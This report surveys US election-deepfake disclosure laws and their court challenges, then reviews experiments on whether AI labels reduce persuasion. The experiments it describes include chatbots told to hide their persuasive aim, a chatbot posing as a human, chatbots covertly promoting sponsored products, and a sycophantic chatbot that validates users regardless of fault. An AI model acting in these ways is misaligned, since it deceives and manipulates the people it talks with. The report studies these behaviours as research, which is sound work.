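
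Candidates can sue to stop an ad and claim up to $10,000 in punitive damages on top of any actual losses. The state's Commissioner of Political Practices can also investigate complaints. A first violation leads to a civil penalty, a second can bring six months in jail, and a third is a felony with up to two years in prison.

The law applies only to false depictions, so it would not cover the fuel-tax chatbot described earlier, which argues with voters but doesn't imitate anyone. California's SB 1001 would cover the chatbot only if it deceived voters about the content of its messages.

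### The compelled-speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. When a law requires a message because of what a speaker says about politics, judges usually ask whether the state has a compelling reason and whether a narrower law would work. States can answer that voters need to know what is real, and that requiring a disclaimer still allows the ad to run. They can also cite *Citizens United* (2010), in which the Supreme Court struck down limits on political spending but upheld, by eight votes to one, a rule that ads must name their sponsors.

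California lost a court case about satire over its 2024 law AB 2839. The law banned people from maliciously distributing deceptive election deepfakes in the months around an election, and allowed parody only if it was labeled. Christopher Kohls, who makes videos under the name Mr. Reagan, had posted a mock campaign ad with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. The label had to be as large as the largest other text in the video, and Kohls objected that it would fill his screen.

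The *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024. Judge John Mendez accepted that deepfakes pose real risks but found that the law restricted far too much speech and that its required label forced parodists to dilute their message. He left in place the requirement that audio-only recordings include a spoken disclosure. In August 2025 he struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment. He also struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, because it conflicted with the federal law that shields websites from liability for users' posts.

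Montana exempts satire altogether, so its law was a better test of whether a disclaimer duty can survive a legal challenge. Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, challenged the law with his political action committee, a group that raises and spends money on elections. They had sent mailers with AI-generated images of candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun pins, to represent bills those candidates had supported. Another mailer showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump. The candidates and their allies filed complaints.

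Bartel's lawyers argued that the law punishes speech for its viewpoint and "compels government-drafted disclaimers" (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen*, 2026). Janet Ellis, the Democratic state senator who sponsored the law, answered that it "just requires disclosure" and does not stop anyone from publishing (KTVQ, *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*).

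Just before a hearing in August 2026, the commissioner conceded that the mailers were satire and promised to dismiss the complaints, which had been pending for months (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*). Judge Susan Watters still ruled on the law, finding on 16 September that it likely violates the First Amendment (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). She thought the earlier complaints gave Bartel good reason to fear enforcement (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, 2026). Her order protects only Bartel and his committee while the case continues.

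Ellis is right that disclosure restricts speech less than a ban, but Montana's disclaimer makes a campaign describe its own ad as false, rather than just say that AI made an image. Few campaigns would pay to run an ad with that label. Bartel also faced months of uncertainty despite the exemption for satire. A short, neutral notice on every AI-made ad, whether it praised or attacked a candidate, would be easier to defend because it would favour no viewpoint. The California and Montana rulings don't settle whether such a notice is constitutional.

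Minnesota goes further than Montana by banning deepfakes meant to influence elections, even if they are labeled, and its law is still in force. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend it because the legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months to ask (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)). That reasoning is little help to other states defending their laws.

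### How viewers react to the disclaimers

In 2024, researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed more than 1,000 people political ads by fictional candidates, some with AI disclaimers. Participants rated candidates as less trustworthy and less appealing when their ads carried a disclaimer, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. With attack ads, the disclaimer hurt the attacker more than the target, and participants rated the target as more trustworthy. In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Scott Brennen, who led the team, listed the harm to candidates who use AI among the surprising findings.

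Legislators arguably want this effect for deceptive attack ads, because a campaign that expects to lose trust has a reason not to fabricate footage. But a candidate who uses AI only to generate a sunrise behind a slogan could lose trust too. Participants from both parties still wanted disclaimers on any ad that used AI, even harmlessly. The study used fictional candidates, which probably made the effect look larger than it would be in a real race, where many voters already know whom they trust. Viewers may also have trusted the candidate less while still believing the ad's claims.

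A study by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, which added AI disclaimers to both real and fake videos, suggests that people react to the disclaimer itself. Viewers became more sceptical of the message even when the video contained no AI content, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. If a disclaimer makes people doubt real footage too, it does not help them tell real from fake. Political consultants have an obvious interest in showing that disclaimers do harm, but the finding fits the New York University results.

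These penalties give campaigns a reason not to disclose their use of AI when the law doesn't require it. Consultants' own ethics might restrain them. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports a survey in which only 20% of Republican consultants and 11% of Democratic ones thought it ethical to make an ad entirely with AI without disclosing it. When the use of AI was disclosed, 68% and 56% thought it ethical.

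### The 2026 midterms

AI-made campaign ads are becoming more common, FiftyPlusOne reported. A month before the November 2026 midterms, Gomez told the Associated Press that groups with undisclosed donors had already used AI to make candidates appear to make inflammatory comments, according to ABC News. In Montana, Watters's order came in time for Bartel's committee to run the AI-generated ads it had planned for that autumn's legislative races, Lutey reported.

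Campaigns could legally run many AI-made ads without a disclaimer. A law like Montana's does not require one on an AI-generated street scene, and no federal rule requires one on a deepfake of a candidate.

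## Does telling people they are dealing with an AI make it less persuasive?

Many disclosure laws assume that people are harder to persuade when they are told they are dealing with an AI. Researchers test this by giving everyone the same AI-written message or chatbot, showing a notice to a randomly chosen group, and comparing how much people's opinions change. Most of these experiments have found that a notice disclosing only that AI is involved does little to make an argument less persuasive. Notices have reduced sales much more, and they slightly reduce belief in headlines, including true ones.

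### Labels on written arguments

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes or the liability of social media platforms. The researchers chose topics on which few people hold firm views, because the argument had to persuade some readers before a label could reduce its effect. One group was told that an "expert AI model" had written the text, another that a human policy expert had, and a third was told nothing about the author.

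Support for the policies moved by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The shift differed by only 0.11 points between readers who saw the AI label and those who saw no label. Readers who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the readers who saw a label, 92% believed it. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people judged the message to be or whether they would share it. Among older readers, however, the message was less persuasive with the AI label than with the human one.

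The word "expert" may have given the AI some authority that a plain "AI-generated" label would not. The messages also relied on evidence, which readers can weigh without knowing who compiled it. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that a label might reduce persuasiveness more when an AI imitates a personal appeal.

### A campaigning chatbot, with and without its instructions

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested the idea behind Article 50's chatbot rule in the week before it took effect. They asked 1,500 UK adults for their opinion on one of 60 policies, had them chat with a bot that argued for it, and then asked again. Participants understood that the bot was contacting them for a campaign. The researchers told the bot to persuade participants with facts and evidence, and not to reveal this goal.

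The bot was the same for everyone, and the server that ran it had no information about which notice a participant had seen. Only the notices differed:

| Notice | What participants saw | Average shift towards the bot's position (100-point scale) | Share who wrote phrases such as "disagree" or "not convinced" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A plain chat window | 12.6 points | 7.1% |
| Identity disclosure | A card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, on screen for at least ten seconds, then a banner throughout the chat | 13.1 points | 7.5% |
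| Identity and intent disclosure | The same card, plus the position the bot would argue for and its actual instructions, then a banner about its aim | 6.3 points | 15.5% |

The result for identity disclosure is stronger than a finding of "no significant difference". An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out an effect of zero. A small study is often too imprecise to do so, even when a label works. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set the threshold for that at 3.7 points in either direction before collecting data.

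After adjustment for people's starting opinions, the labelled and unlabelled groups differed by 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The label might therefore have reduced persuasion by about two points, roughly a sixth of the bot's effect, but probably not by more. A two-point reduction could matter in a close referendum, but it would be a small effect for a notice that 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered afterwards.

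Telling people that the AI had instructions to change their opinion cut the shift roughly in half. This probably raised their persuasion knowledge, the awareness of a persuasion attempt that Friestad and Wright wrote about in 1994. Telling people only that they are dealing with an AI doesn't reveal such an attempt, because many AI systems just answer questions.

Participants' answers fit this account. Those who saw the bot's instructions scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale of persuasion knowledge than those who saw only the label. The label alone did not raise the score. Participants who saw the instructions also reported arguing back more in their heads, but they were not significantly angrier. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took these measurements after people had given their final opinions, so the results cannot prove that the extra awareness caused the resistance.

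A second experiment suggests that people resist more when they know about a chatbot's slant. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with ChatGPT, which argued for the consensus among economists. ChatGPT changed people's beliefs 28% less when the researchers first warned them that its training data favoured the opposing party than when they gave no warning. People given this warning also wrote more and argued more.

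ChatGPT had instructions to stay truthful in that study, so the warning left more people holding views that most economists reject. A warning protects people from a misleading campaign, but it also makes them harder to correct when they are wrong. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see the same drawback for governments that want to use chatbots to inform the public.

Their own result has several limits. They tested one model with one style of argument, on issues they chose because earlier chatbots had moved opinion on them. People might also stop noticing an intent disclosure after seeing it many times. The notice revealed the bot's aim, its methods and its instruction to hide that aim all at once, so the experiment can't show which part reduced persuasion. The instruction to hide the aim sounds sinister, and a party that openly published its chatbot's instructions would have no reason to include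 it. An honest campaign's disclosure might therefore reduce persuasion by less than half.

### Do labels fail because people already know?

Telling people they are talking to an AI can't put them on guard if they already know. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98% to 99% of participants in every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. If this explains the result, identity disclosure should work better where people can't tell whether they are talking to an AI.

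The written messages are evidence against that explanation. Without a label, only 31% of Gallegos and colleagues' readers thought an AI had written the text, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. The AI label gave most readers new information, but it did not make the message less persuasive.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found much the same in conversation. A chatbot argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. The researchers described it to some people as an AI and to others as an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two groups. But the deception only partly worked. In the "expert" group, 45% clearly wrote about their partner as a human, 21% suspected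 an AI, and the others wrote too little for the researchers to tell.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a more elaborate deception and got a different result. The researchers recruited people with negative attitudes to Covid vaccines and had a chatbot challenge a Covid conspiracy theory they believed. Some participants knew it was an AI. Others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and the researchers added typing delays, spelling mistakes and "office hours" to make this believable. Confidence in the theory fell by about 13 points when people believed their partner was human, and by 7 when they knew it was an AI. The researchers had expected the chatbot to be more persuasive when people knew it was an AI.

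Part of that gap may arise because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. The researchers acknowledge that the remaining participants may have been more gullible, although the two groups did not differ in age, education or initial belief. People may also be warier of AI on health than on other subjects.

Taken together, the experiments suggest that disclosure is most likely to reduce persuasion when a bot convincingly poses as a person, as the bots targeted by California's SB 1001 do, though even then the evidence is mixed. When people already recognise that they are talking to a chatbot, a prominent AI label makes them almost no more resistant.

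### Fuller warnings that changed little

Disclosing more than the bot's identity doesn't always make it less persuasive either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, after secretly marking a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people picked one. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that merely listed sponsored books first, but it reached 61.2% when the chatbot was instructed to promote them.

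The researchers then warned another group that the chatbot would promote some products, and labeled those products "Sponsored". This group still chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time. The drop of 5.7 points was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the warning and labels had no effect, because the published margins of error are compatible with anything from no drop to one of about 12 points.

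Shoppers may have resisted less than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants because they had little to lose by accepting a sponsored book. A reader can know that a shop is promoting a novel and still want to read it. The warning shoppers received was also less specific, since it did not include the chatbot's instructions or describe how the chatbot would persuade them.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that treated whatever they had done as justified. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A stronger banner, warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong, made people trust the chatbot slightly less, but they remained just as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing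 to apologise or make amends.

This is a concern for laws on companion chatbots, which often rely on reminding users that they are talking to an AI. People can discount a campaigner's argument by looking for flaws in it, but they have less to argue with when a chatbot tells them they behaved well. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that developers need to change how the models behave.

### Sales calls

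Disclosure had a far larger effect in sales calls. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a scripted call from a bot or a human worker. Undisclosed bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot said at the start of the call that it was a bot, purchases fell by almost 80%.

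People hanging up accounted for only part of the drop in sales. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were also curt and bought less, because they thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Disclosure reduced sales less when it came later in the call and among customers who had used AI before. Far more people have used AI now than in 2019, so a company that repeated the experiment today might lose fewer sales.

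*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* reports a smaller effect in a field experiment with 11,000 truck drivers. A truck-sharing platform had a voice bot call the drivers about orders, and they were around 11% less likely to respond when it disclosed at the beginning that it was a bot. Adding filler words and interjections made drivers more responsive, even when the bot also disclosed its identity. A company can therefore comply with a disclosure rule and recover some of the lost business by making its bot sound more human.

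Neither experiment contradicts the findings on political arguments. A customer deciding whether to buy from a caller has to judge the caller's competence and honesty as well as the pitch. Customers could also easily protect themselves by hanging up, and nobody was paying them to listen.

### Headlines and pictures

Headlines contain little argument to assess, so readers may rely more on the source. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline as AI-generated made people less likely to believe or share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was small, at 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a "False" label.

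Altay and Gilardi found that readers took "AI-generated" to mean an AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. When readers were told that the AI had only polished the text or written a first draft, the label no longer made them sceptical. This supports the EU's decision to exempt text that an editor has reviewed, because a label with no explanation on such an article could mislead readers about how much a human had contributed.

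Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, found a worse outcome in China, where labeling health posts as AI-generated made accurate posts less credible and false ones more credible. They showed 433 people social media posts, some with the label in red. Lin and Zhang suggest that people associate machines with objectivity, which could help a false claim that sounds factual. The experiment used only eight posts, so other researchers would need to repeat it before legislators relied on it.

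Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, reviewed 47 studies and found that most comparisons showed no difference in trust or credibility between news attributed to AI and news attributed to humans. Only ten of the studies tested explicit disclosure, and their results mostly showed no effect or depended on the circumstances. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that labels lowered perceived accuracy but otherwise had limited effects.

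Labels are more clearly useful on deceptive images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labeling an AI-generated image reduced people's belief in the claim it implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The labels reduced people's willingness to share the image by less. An AI label is much more relevant to whether a photograph is evidence that something happened than to whether an argument for a tax cut is sound.

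### The dispute between critics and defenders

Critics of disclosure rules have good evidence that telling people they are dealing with an AI does little to protect them from its arguments. In *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, a 2025 Stanford HAI policy brief, Gallegos and colleagues conclude that labels may not be enough on their own and recommend considering media literacy education and reducing the spread of AI-generated content. Ibrahim and colleagues add that warnings may give "a false sense of protection", which is plausible, but their experiment did not test whether people become less careful because they expect a warning.

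Evidence also supports the critics' claim that labels discredit true content, though the effect on headlines is small and a clearer label can remove it. Critics also object that dishonest operators will leave the label off, as Steve Kramer would presumably have done with his fake Biden call. The experiments can't test this, because the researchers controlled who saw a notice, but they do show why an operator might be tempted. A seller that stands to lose most of its sales by disclosing its bot has an obvious motive to hide it, and Ballot and colleagues warn that their results give malicious actors a motive too.

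If honest users label their content and dishonest ones don't, the missing label could mislead people. Altay and Gilardi cite earlier fact-checking research in which labelling only some false stories made the unlabelled ones seem more believable. This risk is as much a reason for enforcement and for hidden marks that software can detect as it is a reason against labels.

Defenders of disclosure laws can reply that helping people resist persuasion is only one purpose of disclosure, and that these results don't affect people's right to know when they are dealing with an AI. Most of Altay and Gilardi's participants also favoured labelling AI-generated content, although the labels made them doubt true headlines.

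There is less evidence on trust and accountability. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who saw the bot's instructions thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, but people who saw only the AI label did not. No experiment described here followed people long enough to show whether routine disclosure makes them trust companies or campaigns more over the years.

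The best empirical argument for disclosure laws is that a label may lead people to ignore a bot before any conversation starts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could not measure this effect because they required participants to complete two rounds of chat. A voter who gets an unexpected message can delete it as soon as they see that an AI sent it, leaving the chatbot no chance to persuade them. The truck drivers' lower response rate suggests that this effect is real, though it may be modest. A campaign could measure it by randomly adding the notice to some of its first messages and comparing the reply rates.
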